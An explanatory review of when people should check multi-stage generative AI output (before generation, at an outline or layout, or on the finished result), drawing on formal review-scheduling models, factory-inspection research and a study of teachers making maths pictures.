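# Where to place human oversight in multi-stage generative AI, and how its timing affects correctness and user agency

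## The three points at which a person can intervene

Many generative AI systems produce text, pictures, computer code and other material in stages. A system that writes research reports, for instance, interprets the user's request, draws up an outline, searches for material and then writes. A sequence in which each step uses the result of the one before is called a pipeline. The outline is an intermediate structure. Other systems use a plan, a page layout, a list of assumptions or a set of tests instead.

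*When Should Teachers Control AI Generation for Mathematics Visuals?* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) directly compares three points at which a person can intervene in a pipeline: before generation, at the intermediate structure, and on the finished output. The choice of point can affect how many errors survive, how much work the checking takes, and whether people still feel in charge of the result.

### Why the work comes in stages

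Developers usually split a large task into stages to improve accuracy, because a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handles small tasks better than large ones. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers, describes this as giving up speed for accuracy "by making each LLM call an easier task". One of its examples is a program that writes an outline, checks it against set criteria, and then writes the document from it. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of report-writing systems, says planning makes answers more reliable because the system can work through a hard question one sub-question at a time.

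An outline can also improve the writing. *FS-Researcher* (2026) found that a report written in one go was little more than a string of facts, so its system makes an outline first and then writes one section per session. Image generators often get the number and position of objects wrong, and a layout of labelled boxes lets a person settle both before the image is generated.

Some developers reject the split between planning and writing. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) presents a system that revises its plan as it writes, on the grounds that fixing the plan first limits how insightful a report can be. With such a system, a person has no settled outline to inspect.

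### One mistake, seen from three places

Suppose an officer at a town council types, "Write a report on how the cost of school meals has changed since 2015." The officer wants to know what the meals cost the council, but the system takes "cost" to mean the price that parents pay. Nothing else goes wrong. The search is thorough, the sums are right and the prose is clear.

**Pre-generation control** is stating or clarifying what one wants before the system produces anything. At this point, the only problem the officer could notice is an ambiguous word. The officer could write "cost to the council" instead, but would first have to notice that the word has two readings, which is hard for someone with only one in mind. The system can help by asking. According to *Deep research in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for a product of this type, ChatGPT may ask the user clarifying questions before it starts.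 *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) breaks the difficulty of pre-generation control into knowing what the model can do, how to phrase the instruction, and what to expect back.

The system next produces an outline with five headings, the second of which is "Meal prices for families". The officer can spot the misreading there in a minute and change the heading to "Council spending on meals". No work is lost, because the search has not begun. This is **mid-generation control**, in which the person inspects, edits or confirms an intermediate structure before the system completes the output. It works here because the heading is specific. If it had been "Trends in meal costs", the officer would have missed the same misunderstanding.

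If the officer lets the outline through, the finished draft arrives with twelve pages of tables and links, and every figure matches its source. An officer could spend an hour checking the citations and find nothing wrong, but would see the problem at once by asking what the first table is for. This is a silent error, meaning one that gives no visible sign such as a crash or a failed test. **Post-generation control** means checking and editing the finished output directly. It comes too late to fix this mistake easily, because the draft does not contain the council's spending and editing can't add it. The officer could have corrected a wrong digit in a table in a few seconds.

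The example is invented, but the pattern is familiar to researchers in the field. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes how a flawed plan leads to fluent text that hides the flaw, and how an automatic reviewer that relies on the same plan misses that the report answers the wrong question. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) divided each run of several report-writing systems into three equal parts and traced chains of errors to their origins. In Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first part.

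That favours checking early, but only for some systems and some mistakes. The same researchers found that more than 40% of errors in an open-source system from Salesforce occurred in the last part, where a check on the plan could not have caught them. Faulty steps also don't always spoil the result. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 36.9% of successful runs contained an error, so a person who stopped the system at each one would do a fair amount of needless work.

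A later stage can also ruin something that was right. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) ran test questions through a planner, an executor and a critic, all language models, and recorded a "harm" whenever the executor or critic turned a right answer into a wrong one. The same can happen with pictures. Li and colleagues use the example of a sum about three trays with two cupcakes each. A teacher can approve a layout with six cupcakes and still get a picture with five.

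### Where the borders blur

The officer who reads the incorrect draft and types "I meant the cost to the council" acts after one generation and before the next. Li and colleagues faced a similar case with one of their own tools, which let teachers brush over part of a finished picture and ask for a change, such as one more cupcake. They classed this as pre-generation control because the teacher could only give an instruction and wait for a new picture.

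In *Interactive AI Alignment*, Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) classify interventions by subject instead of by time. A person and a system have to agree on what to make and how to make it, and the person then has to be able to assess the result. They point out that the two kinds of agreement can come before, during or after the output. Their oddest case is a spreadsheet tool in which the intermediate structure comes after the output it describes. The tool writes code, translates it into plain-language steps that the user can edit, and then writes new code from the edited steps.

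A workable rule is to classify an intervention by what the person changes. Changing the request is pre-generation control over what is generated next, changing the plan is mid-generation control, and changing the output is post-generation control. By this rule, the spreadsheet user exercises mid-generation control, although slightly late.

An earlier map of the same territory has five regions. Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, reviewed 70 papers on text generation and sorted the interactions in them by what the person does:

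- guiding the model with keywords or settings
- selecting or rating finished candidates
- post-editing a draft
- editing interactively, with the model revising its text after each change
- writing the text oneself while the model makes suggestions

Guiding gives the person control before generation. Selecting and post-editing both come after it, but only post-editing changes the text. In the last two, the person and the model take turns so quickly that the distinction between before and after mostly doesn't apply. None of the five has the person inspect an outline, perhaps because few systems of the time made one.

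### Steering, verifying and approving

A person who intervenes at a given point may be steering, verifying or approving. Steering means changing what the system will do, verifying means finding out whether something is right, and approving means letting the system continue. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a manual for programmers, separates steering from approving. The programmer asks for a plan and can send it back with comments, such as a request for less history and more comparison with competitors. The research starts only when the programmer changes a setting, and in the manual's example the programmer also sends the message "Plan looks good!" A programmer can approve a plan this way without reading it, so an approval shows that a person let the work continue but is weak evidence that anyone verified it.

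The effort needed to verify an output varies enormously. A user may be able to tell at a glance whether a picture suits its purpose. At the other extreme, Terry and colleagues recall that twelve referees spent four years on a machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a problem about packing spheres, and could not certify that it was correct. Terry and colleagues also distinguish verifying an output from understanding it. Understanding is harder, since a user may be able to see that a program does its job without following how.

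In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) described the difficulties of steering and verifying as two gulfs between people and machines. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and the actions the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the machine displays and what the person wants to know, which is whether they are closer to their goal. In Norman's example, a writer thinks a draft letter looks wrong and decides to use block paragraphs. The writer has to work out that this means replacing the code ".pp" with ".sp", then format the file again to see whether the letter looks better. A written prompt seems to close the first gulf, since the writer can ask for a better-looking letter, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people regularly leave out detail the model needs. Norman warned that delay widens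 the second gulf because users forget exactly what they intended. A research run can take several minutes, and an outline gives the person something to evaluate before the wait begins.

### What the studies measure

Experiments on timing rarely measure the same thing, and several of their measures sound alike. The table applies each to the school-meals report.

| Outcome | Meaning | In the school-meals report |
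|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Agreement of the output with a standard that others can check | The figures match the published ones |
| Intent alignment | Agreement of the output with what this user wanted, which may have no outside standard | The report deals with the council's spending |
| Verification effort | The time and attention a person spends finding out whether something is right | A minute on the outline, or an hour on the citations |
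| Predictability | How well a person can foresee what the system will do with an instruction or edit | A new heading changes one section and leaves the rest alone |
| Sense of agency | The feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, their outcomes | The officer feels that the new heading brought about the new section |
| Ownership | The feeling that a piece of work is one's own | The officer would sign the report |
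| Calibrated trust | Trusting the system when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong | The officer accepts the figures and rejects the reading of "cost" |

Improving one of these does not necessarily improve another. The officer's first draft has every figure correct but fails on intent alignment. A system that always reads "cost" as the price to parents becomes entirely predictable to anyone who has used it twice, but it still misinterprets this officer's request each time.

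Wanting a text to feel like one's own can conflict with saving effort. Cheng and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had tried mock-ups of their five interactions. Many disliked using a machine-written summary after only a light edit because it felt like plagiarism. They wanted to rewrite it in their own words, but one thought this would take as long as writing a summary from scratch.

In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) reviewed 134 papers and found that agency and control were often confused. They use "control" for the means of carrying out an intention, such as a slider or an edit box, and "agency" for starting an action on purpose and feeling that one is directing its outcome. An interface can add sliders without making users feel much more in charge of the outcome. Researchers can measure this feeling in several ways,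 and the results may not agree.

The mock-ups also show that trust can have little to do with performance. One of them had sliders for the length and style of a summary, and one participant thought that being able to play with the settings might make the tool easier to trust. The research team had prepared all the summaries by hand, with no AI behind the sliders, so any trust the sliders inspired could not have reflected a model's accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do, and cautions that a questionnaire about trust is a poor guide to whether people's reliance is appropriate.

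Over-reliance is the failure that matters most for oversight. It means accepting a wrong output because the system produced it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) extend the term to handing over decisions that a person should have kept, and stress that it is a behaviour, usually an unintended one. Fluent, confident prose and lack of time both encourage it. In one of their cases, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. The opposite failure, under-reliance, is rejecting output that was right. Attempts to remedy these failures have had mixed results. Across the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they counted seven in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made things worse and six with no clear effect. Nearly all of the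 22 tested novices. Over-reliance can also occur before the output is finished. For example, an officer over-relies if they skim the outline, find it professional-looking and approve "Meal prices for families" before the system has started writing the report.

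## Formal models of when a check pays and where to place it

A reviewer can make a result worse. The council officer might correct a wrong heading, but might also misread a right heading and change it to a wrong one. Whether checking helps on average depends on how often each happens and how good the work was to begin with. A simple illustrative model makes this relationship exact.

### When a single check improves the result

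Suppose a stage gives a right result with probability *a*. A reviewer looks at every result, repairs a wrong one with probability *c* and spoils a right one with probability *h*. After the check, the share of right results is *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. This is an improvement only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *ah*.

The left side is the share of all results that the reviewer repairs, and the right side is the share that the reviewer spoils.

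A reviewer might repair half of the wrong results (*c* = 0.5) and spoil one right result in twenty (*h* = 0.05). If the system is right 70% of the time, the reviewer repairs 15 results in every hundred and spoils 3.5, so accuracy rises to 81.5%. If the system is right 95% of the time, the reviewer repairs only 2.5 results in every hundred and spoils 4.75, so accuracy falls to 92.75%. The two effects balance when the system's accuracy *a* equals *c*/(*c* + *h*), which is about 0.91 here, and above that point the same reviewer lowers accuracy.

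Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for extra calls to a language model. The repair rate must be more than three times the spoiling rate when the system is 75% accurate, and more than 19 times when it is 95% accurate. Because the repair rate cannot exceed 100%, a reviewer who spoils more than one in 19 right answers cannot improve the accuracy of a system that is right 95% of the time.

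The two rates also depend on which model checks the other's work. Reitich had one small language model, Llama 3.2, solve 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again with a worked solution from another, Mistral. Llama repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral repaired 263 answers and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

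Revision can raise a model's overall accuracy while spoiling many of its correct answers. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), 29 freely downloadable models revised their own answers without new information. One of them gained 25.5 percentage points on school mathematics problems while spoiling 19.1% of the answers it had got right. On yes-or-no reading questions, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models. When five models revised their own answers to materials-science questions in *MatSciBench* (2025), they spoiled 342 and repaired 233. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, as the inequality predicts, because those had the most right answers to spoil.

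People also spoil correct work, including correct plans, but few studies measure both how often they fix errors and how often they spoil correct work. *EduPanel* (2026) comes close. Experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, caught 44% of the planted errors, and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If every catch had led to a repair and every false alarm to a spoiled rating, checking would have stopped helping once about 81% of the AI's ratings were correct. But the experts often noticed a problem without changing their own rating. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

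The limit remains even when the check is repeated. In the illustrative model, accuracy goes from 70% to 81.5%, then 86.7%, then 89.0%, and never passes 90.9%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* derives a curve of the same shape for models that repeatedly revise their own answers, with the distance to a ceiling shrinking by a constant factor each round. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, find a similar trade-off for a person questioning a model about a single claim. Each further question makes a false claim less likely to survive but gives a true claim another chance to fail.

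The repair rate is unlikely to stay constant either. *The two inspector problem*, a study of industrial inspection, describes a "fault rate effect", in which inspectors detect fewer defects at each successive reinspection. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) raises the same concern about AI, because errors become rarer as systems improve and people are disproportionately bad at finding rare things. So *c* may fall when it would need to rise to satisfy the inequality.

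### Counting the reviewer's time

The inequality leaves out the time that checking takes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares the minutes spent looking for an error with the minutes lost later if it is missed. In one example, looking for an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it takes up 600 minutes of someone's time. Checking saves time overall only if the system is wrong more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of the time.

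Above that threshold, the best amount of checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. If a system is wrong 10% of the time, the best checking time is about 12 minutes. A reviewer who knows the error rate and checks for the ideal time lets through errors at a rate of 0.85%, whether the system is wrong 10% of the time or 2%. A better system therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is good enough to leave unchecked. Making errors easier to find does reduce the rate of errors that get through, because halving the search time halves the threshold. This is one argument for checking an outline, provided the error is visible in it.

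In this model, trusting a system too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. A reviewer who thinks a system is ten times more reliable than it is can save about 12 minutes per task but add 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is adds only seven minutes. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer of short financial briefs. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The test involved no people, and the model assumes that a reviewer never makes the work worse.

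*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and verify the result. The worker weighs their own effort against their own stake in success, which may be smaller than the employer's. Even a worker with perfectly accurate beliefs about the AI can therefore check less than the employer would want. For any given amount of checking, the worker's gain is proportional to how much they delegate, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. As a result, two workers with almost the same skill at verification can work in completely different ways.

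### Spacing a fixed number of reviews

These models cover whether to check, whereas *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) covers when. In its model, a system works through *T* stages and a person can stop it for review *K* times. The review schedule is the set of stages at which the person stops it.

Suppose the school-meals report has ten sections, the system writes them one at a time, and the officer can do at most three reviews. The officer's intention for the whole report implies a requirement for each section. The system has only the original request and whatever the officer tells it at the reviews, so it writes each section as its best guess at the requirement. To make the problem manageable, Luo and Ding reduce each section and each requirement to a number, and a section's error is the squared difference between the two.

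Luo and Ding assume that the expected error of the system's guess for a section depends only on how many stages have passed since the last review, and that it rises with that number. In their simplest version, the requirement shifts by a random amount from each section to the next. The expected error *r* sections after a review is σ²*r*, where σ² measures the size of the shifts, so the third section after a review has three times the expected error of the first.

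A review multiplies the error in the sections written since the previous review by a revision factor κ between 0 and 1, so κ = 0.5 halves that error. Sections written after the last review keep all their error. Reviewing after section *s* costs λ*s*, because the officer rereads the draft from the beginning each time.

The aim is to choose the schedule *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ that makes the total loss as small as possible:

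*J* = E[ Σ (*w*ₜ − *Z*ₜ)² ] + λ(*s*₁ + … + *s*ₖ)

Here *w*ₜ is section *t* of the final report and *Z*ₜ is its requirement. The first part is the expected error summed over all *T* sections, and the second is the cost of the reviews.

If reviews cost nothing, the best schedule spaces them almost evenly, so that the gaps between reviews differ by at most one section. Each section added to a gap has a larger error than any already in it, so it is better to move a section from a long gap to a short one. With ten sections, three reviews and κ = 0.5, the officer should review after sections 3, 6 and 9.

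Luo and Ding's main theorem covers reviews that take more effort as the draft gets longer. In any optimal schedule, each gap between reviews is at least as long as the one before it. The stretch before the first review counts as a gap, but the stretch after the last does not. Suppose a schedule has a gap of four sections followed by a gap of two. Swapping them leaves the total error unchanged, because the schedule still has the same two gaps. But the review between them now comes two sections earlier, so the officer has less to read, which means the original schedule wasn't optimal.

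If reading effort rises steeply enough, the best schedule places one of the *K* reviews after each of the first *K* stages and leaves later stages unreviewed.

Luo and Ding also give an algorithm that finds the best schedule in the simplest version. Its only inputs are the number of stages, the number of reviews, κ, and a ratio η = λ/σ², which compares the burden of reading one more section with the drift from one section to the next. For the officer's report, the algorithm starts with three gaps of one section each, then places the other seven sections one by one where each adds the least loss. Adding a section to a gap that already has *d* sections adds κ(*d* + 1) in error. It also lengthens every later review, which adds 3η if the section goes before the first review, 2η if between the first and second, and η if between the second and third. Adding a section after the last review creates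 no extra reading, but the section keeps its full error.

The table shows the results for κ = 0.5, with error and cost in units of σ².

| Cost ratio η | Review after sections | Successive gaps | Unreviewed at the end | Remaining error | Review cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 10.5 | 3 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 7 | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 29.5 | 42 | 71.5 |

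The last row shows that fixing the number of reviews in advance can increase the total loss, because the model finds the best place for each review but doesn't determine how many the person should make. At η = 7, even the best arrangement of three reviews is worse than no reviews, which would give a loss of 55. A single review after section 2 would reduce the loss to 51.5.

### Tests with language models in the human's role

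Luo and Ding tried six schedules on two ten-stage tasks. In both, one language model did the work and another played the human, with access to a full description of the intended final product.

One task was to write the "related work" section of a scientific paper, which places the paper among earlier research. For each of 40 conference papers, the writing model had only the title and abstract. The model in the human's role gave feedback based on the paper's real related-work section. A third language model scored the final text from 1 to 10 for coverage and factual accuracy. Review effort was the amount of draft text read at the reviews.

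The other task was to build a web page from a short prompt, one section at a time. The model in the human's role compared screenshots with a document describing the intended design. The judge scored ten pages on how well they matched that design and how clear the layout was. Luo and Ding set the cost of each review equal to its stage number rather than measuring it.

| Schedule | Reviews after stages | Related work: quality ± standard error | Related work: cost | Web pages: quality ± standard error | Web pages: cost |
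|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | none | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 | 0 |
| Burst-Early | 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 511 | 6.21 ± 0.30 | 6 |
| Tilt-Early | 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 819 | 7.74 ± 0.21 | 10 |
| Spread | 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 1,122 | 7.04 ± 0.23 | 14 |
| Uniform | 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 1,180 | 7.56 ± 0.20 | 15 |
| Burst-Late | 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 1,797 | 6.58 ± 0.26 | 24 |

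Three reviews were clearly better than none on both tasks, but the evidence about their timing is much weaker. On related work, the best and worst schedules with reviews are only 0.20 points apart, and each score has a standard error of between 0.12 and 0.18. The scores are not good evidence that any of the five schedules produced better text than the others. Burst-Late required more than three times as much reading as Burst-Early, but a reviewer who rereads a growing draft will always read more by starting late.

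Timing seems to have mattered more for the web pages. Tilt-Early scored about 1.5 points higher than Burst-Early and more than a point higher than Burst-Late, both large differences relative to the standard errors. Luo and Ding describe Burst-Late as having the worst quality of the five, but Burst-Early scored lower in their results. Bunching the reviews worked badly whether they came early or late. Tilt-Early's lead over Uniform, 0.18 points across ten pages, is too small to mean much.

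The Uniform schedule is also a poor test of the theorem, because it follows the theorem's rule that gaps never shrink. Its gaps are 2, 3 and 3, and the algorithm recommends exactly this schedule when η = 0.2. Burst-Late, with gaps of 7, 1 and 1, is the only one of the five schedules that breaks the rule, and it is an extreme case. A schedule whose gaps shrink gradually, such as reviews after stages 4, 7 and 9, would have been a more useful comparison.

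In both tasks, the same model simulated the human and judged the work, using the same statement of the goal, so a high score may partly reflect how well the work matched that model's preferences. Unlike real people, the simulated human never got tired, hurried or confused about the goal. People also miss silent errors even when looking for them.

### What the theorem depends on

In Luo and Ding's model, reviewers can repair wrong answers but cannot spoil right ones. κ is always below 1, so every review reduces the error in the work, however good the work already was. Modeling a reviewer who spoils right answers would require a κ that can rise above 1, and an additional check by that reviewer might do harm even if reading took no time or effort.

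The theorem is also a weaker argument for early review than it first appears, because the only advantage of early review in the model is its lower cost. An early review removes no more error than a late one after a gap of the same length. Luo and Ding explain the theorem partly by suggesting that early feedback quickly narrows the range of things the system might produce, but the swapping argument doesn't depend on that effect.

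That leaves out the usual reason for checking early, which is that an early mistake can ruin everything built on it. Luo and Ding assume that the content of earlier drafts doesn't affect what a later section needs, and that a section's error depends only on its distance from the last review. Errors that spread to later work, like the misreading of "cost", would probably strengthen the case for early review, at least where most chains of errors begin early, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

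The result depends just as much on the assumption that the officer rereads the entire draft at each review, even though only the newly written sections improve. If the officer read only the new sections, the total amount of reading would depend only on the position of the last review. Nearly even spacing would then be best again, as it is when reviews are free. A tool that highlights changes since the last review could therefore remove the reason for placing reviews early.

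Finally, the model assumes that the person's intention stays fixed. The requirement changes from one section to the next only because the sections serve different purposes. But an officer might see the first tables and realise that the council really needs a comparison with neighbouring towns. The officer could not have made that request in a review held before the tables existed. The model therefore probably undervalues later reviews for work in which people discover what they want by looking at it.

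### Sixty years of factory inspection

Factories had to decide where to place inspections long before generative AI existed. Any manufacturing step can introduce a defect, but inspecting after every step is expensive. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, treated both the amount and the location of inspection as decisions, and showed that the cheapest plan lies at an extreme of the possible allocations. White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, found a version of this result that is easy to apply: under certain conditions, the best plan at each stage is to inspect the whole batch or none of it. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* added a limit on inspection effort, similar to Luo and Ding's fixed number of reviews.

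White's model assumes that inspectors replace the defective items they find with good ones. Later work allowed inspectors to make mistakes, and the simple rules no longer always held. In *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, the best policy at a stage usually, but not always, has a single boundary between inspecting and not inspecting. Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, distinguished inspectors whose error rates are constant from those whose performance varies unpredictably. Under some conditions, the constant error rates significantly affected how many inspection stations a factory should have and where they should go. The unpredictable variation hardly mattered. If the same is true of AI pipelines, a designer needs to know roughly how often reviewers repair and spoil work at each stage, and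 can worry less about unpredictable variation in their performance.

This research also includes a benefit that Luo and Ding's objective omits. Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues (2019) explain in *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* that finding a defect early prevents a factory from doing further work on a faulty part. In the council's case, the equivalent waste is the time and money spent searching for the wrong figures. Adding that waste to the total loss would favour earlier checks, even for a reviewer who reads only what is new.

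The comparison has limits. A factory makes the same part thousands of times, so it can learn how often each step goes wrong, and it can measure each part against a drawing. The officer is ordering one report and will judge it partly by standards that aren't written down.

### Finding the stage and the output most worth reviewing

To place a check well, a designer needs to know how much a correction at each stage would improve the final result. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, defines a measure of this called stage sensitivity:

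Δⱼ = average final error without an intervention − average final error with an intervention at stage *j*

Suppose a system gets 30 of 100 reports wrong, but only 12 wrong when researchers rerun the same requests with outlines that an expert has corrected. The sensitivity to that intervention is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. In the illustrative model of a single check, the intervention is the review itself, and Δ is (1 − *a*)*c* − *ah*.

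Boman developed the measure for the steps inside a language model's processing of a prompt and has not yet published results with it, but the definition fits any pipeline. The measure differs from a count of where errors begin, because many errors may start in the plan and still be easy to fix in the draft, or a later stage may undo the reviewer's corrections. A positive Δ shows that the intervention reduces error, but not that the stage was the sole cause. It also applies only to the intervention tested, since an expert who spends an hour on the outline may achieve far more than an officer who glances at it.

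The same reasoning applies to choosing which finished outputs to review when there are too many to check them all. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that reviewing the outputs that look most likely to be wrong can waste a reviewer's time on errors the reviewer cannot fix. They score each answer by multiplying its probability of being wrong by how repairable the error is and how much harm it would do, then dividing by the cost of the review.

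They tested the idea on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. They had deliberately made half of the answers wrong, and they had enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value sent almost the same number of wrong answers to review. But the risk ranking found about 43 errors that could be repaired from the available evidence, compared with about 102 for the review-value ranking. After repairs, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the review-value ranking.

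The review-value ranking selected nearly all the numerical errors, which a reviewer can correct from a table, but in one detailed run it selected none of the answers that overstated a finding's scope. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity, their ranking left more harm unreviewed than the risk ranking did. The experiment used no human reviewers, assigned every review the same cost, and used fixed rules to decide which errors counted as repairable. It therefore shows that the choice of ranking matters but doesn't measure how much a real reviewer would gain.

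Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to bring both to 76% reliability.

How easily an error can be fixed depends on the stage at which it is caught as well as on the error itself. An hour spent reviewing the finished school-meals draft is much less useful than an hour spent reviewing its outline, because fixing the misreading once the draft is written means repeating the search.

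## A direct comparison of the three stages: teachers making mathematics pictures

Li and colleagues at ETH Zurich had 24 primary school teachers make pictures for arithmetic word problems, using separate tools for control before, during and after generation. Such pictures suit a test of oversight because anyone can check them by counting, and a wrong count makes them useless. A child who adds up the cupcakes in a picture that is one short will get the wrong answer.

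### The three tools

The **prompting tool** gave teachers pre-generation control through an interface like an ordinary chatbot's. A language model, GPT-5, classified each message as a request for ideas, a new picture or a change to an existing one. OpenAI's image model GPT-Image-1.5 drew the pictures. Teachers could also brush over a region to request a change there.

The **layout tool** gave teachers control mid-generation. A language model turned the word problem into labelled boxes on a canvas, and teachers could change the boxes' number, position, size and colour. Once a teacher confirmed the layout, the tool sent the problem, a written description of the layout and a screenshot of it to GPT-Image-1.5, which drew the final picture.

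The **object editor** gave teachers post-generation control. It used MATH2VISUAL, the system presented in *Generating Pedagogically Meaningful Visuals for Math Word Problems* (Wang, Rutkiewicz et al., 2025). A language model reads the problem and specifies which objects appear, how many there are and how the groups relate. An ordinary program then places the icons. Teachers could drag, copy, resize or delete each icon, add text, and bring in new icons from a library. The AI did nothing after the first draft, so teachers made all later changes themselves.

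The teachers came from 11 countries and had taught for ten and a half years on average. Each joined a video call of about 70 minutes and thought aloud while working. They watched a short demonstration of each tool and then had about 12 minutes to use it on four problems, one for each basic operation. Li and colleagues varied the order of the tools. After using each tool, the teachers rated ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the session ended with an interview.

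### Correct pictures and ratings

The table gives the count of correct pictures and the average ratings for six of the ten statements.

| | Prompting tool | Layout tool | Object editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with the right number of objects | 11 of 90 (12%) | 70 of 117 (60%) | 91 of 93 (98%) |
| Image matched the number of objects | 3.33 | 5.75 | 6.79 |
| Tool behaved as expected | 4.29 | 4.58 | 6.00 |
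| Confident creating visuals | 5.42 | 5.46 | 6.04 |
| Comfortable using the visuals in teaching | 4.96 | 5.62 | 6.08 |
| Gave ideas for visualising the problem | 5.62 | 5.38 | 5.25 |
| Would use a tool like this again | 5.29 | 5.62 | 5.42 |

Teachers' ratings differed reliably between the tools on only two of the ten statements: that the image matched the number of objects, and that the tool behaved as expected. The object editor scored higher than each of the other tools on both. The layout tool produced a far higher share of correct pictures than the prompting tool, but teachers' ratings of its predictability were not reliably higher. Editing the plan seems to have improved correctness without making the result much easier to predict.

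The other eight statements covered ease of use, confidence, mental effort, frustration, getting the mathematical idea across, comfort with using the pictures in class, ideas, and willingness to use the tool again. Teachers were about as willing to reuse a tool that got the number right in 12% of pictures as one that got it right in 98%.

Some of the ratings were higher than the accuracy of the pictures seems to justify. Seven teachers gave the prompting tool a 6 or 7 for matching the number of objects, but only 11 of its pictures were correct. Even if those seven teachers had made all 11, they would have averaged fewer than two correct pictures each for four problems. Half the teachers gave the layout tool a 7 on the same statement, although four in ten of its pictures were wrong. Either these teachers missed some of the errors or they rated them generously, and it isn't possible to tell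 which from the ratings.

### Why teachers trusted direct edits

Thirteen teachers said that small edits in the object editor, such as copying or deleting one object, had predictable results and left the rest of the picture unchanged. Seven said that the other two tools often changed parts of the picture they had wanted to keep. In terms of the simple model of a single check, asking an image model to fix one cupcake risks spoiling the others, whereas deleting an icon carries almost no such risk.

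Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, tested whether a small wording change affects the number of objects drawn by a different image model. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a freely downloadable model that develops each picture from random noise. They kept the noise and the requested number the same and changed only "a photo of" to "a photograph of". According to an automatic counter, the number of objects shifted by about a fifth on average for requests of two to eight objects, and by about half for requests of 12 to 30. A teacher who rewords a prompt to fix the colour of the trays could easily get a picture with too few cupcakes.

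Twelve teachers could often see what was wrong with a picture from the prompting tool but didn't know how to word the correction or whether a new prompt would cause new problems. Two of them described the process as "guessing how the system will respond". This is an example of Norman's gulf of execution.

The layout tool had a different weakness. Fifteen teachers liked being able to set out the structure but said they still had to verify the final picture. Seven described objects that went missing or turned up in the wrong place after they had approved the layout. One teacher said, "I still have to check what the system actually produces." These teachers had to check both the layout and the picture, because a plan saves verification effort only to the extent that people can rely on the system to carry it out.

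Familiarity may also explain part of the preference. Seven teachers said dragging and copying let them concentrate on accuracy instead of managing the system, and Li and colleagues point out that these actions resemble those in PowerPoint. Of the 24 teachers, 23 said they had made teaching pictures with PowerPoint, Google Slides or Canva, but only 13 said they had used an AI product such as ChatGPT or Midjourney.

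### Different tools for different stages of the work

The teachers had no single favourite. Seven valued the prompting tool for exploring ideas, and one of them would use it to make posters that motivate students. Seven used layouts to organise multiplication problems, where the meaning depends on the grouping. Four singled out the object editor for preparing worksheets quickly.

Fifteen teachers asked for a combination in which the system generates a picture from a prompt and the teacher then edits the objects in it. One wanted to type a request, choose among several pictures and edit the chosen one directly. Another wanted a bank of images with both region-level and object-level editing.

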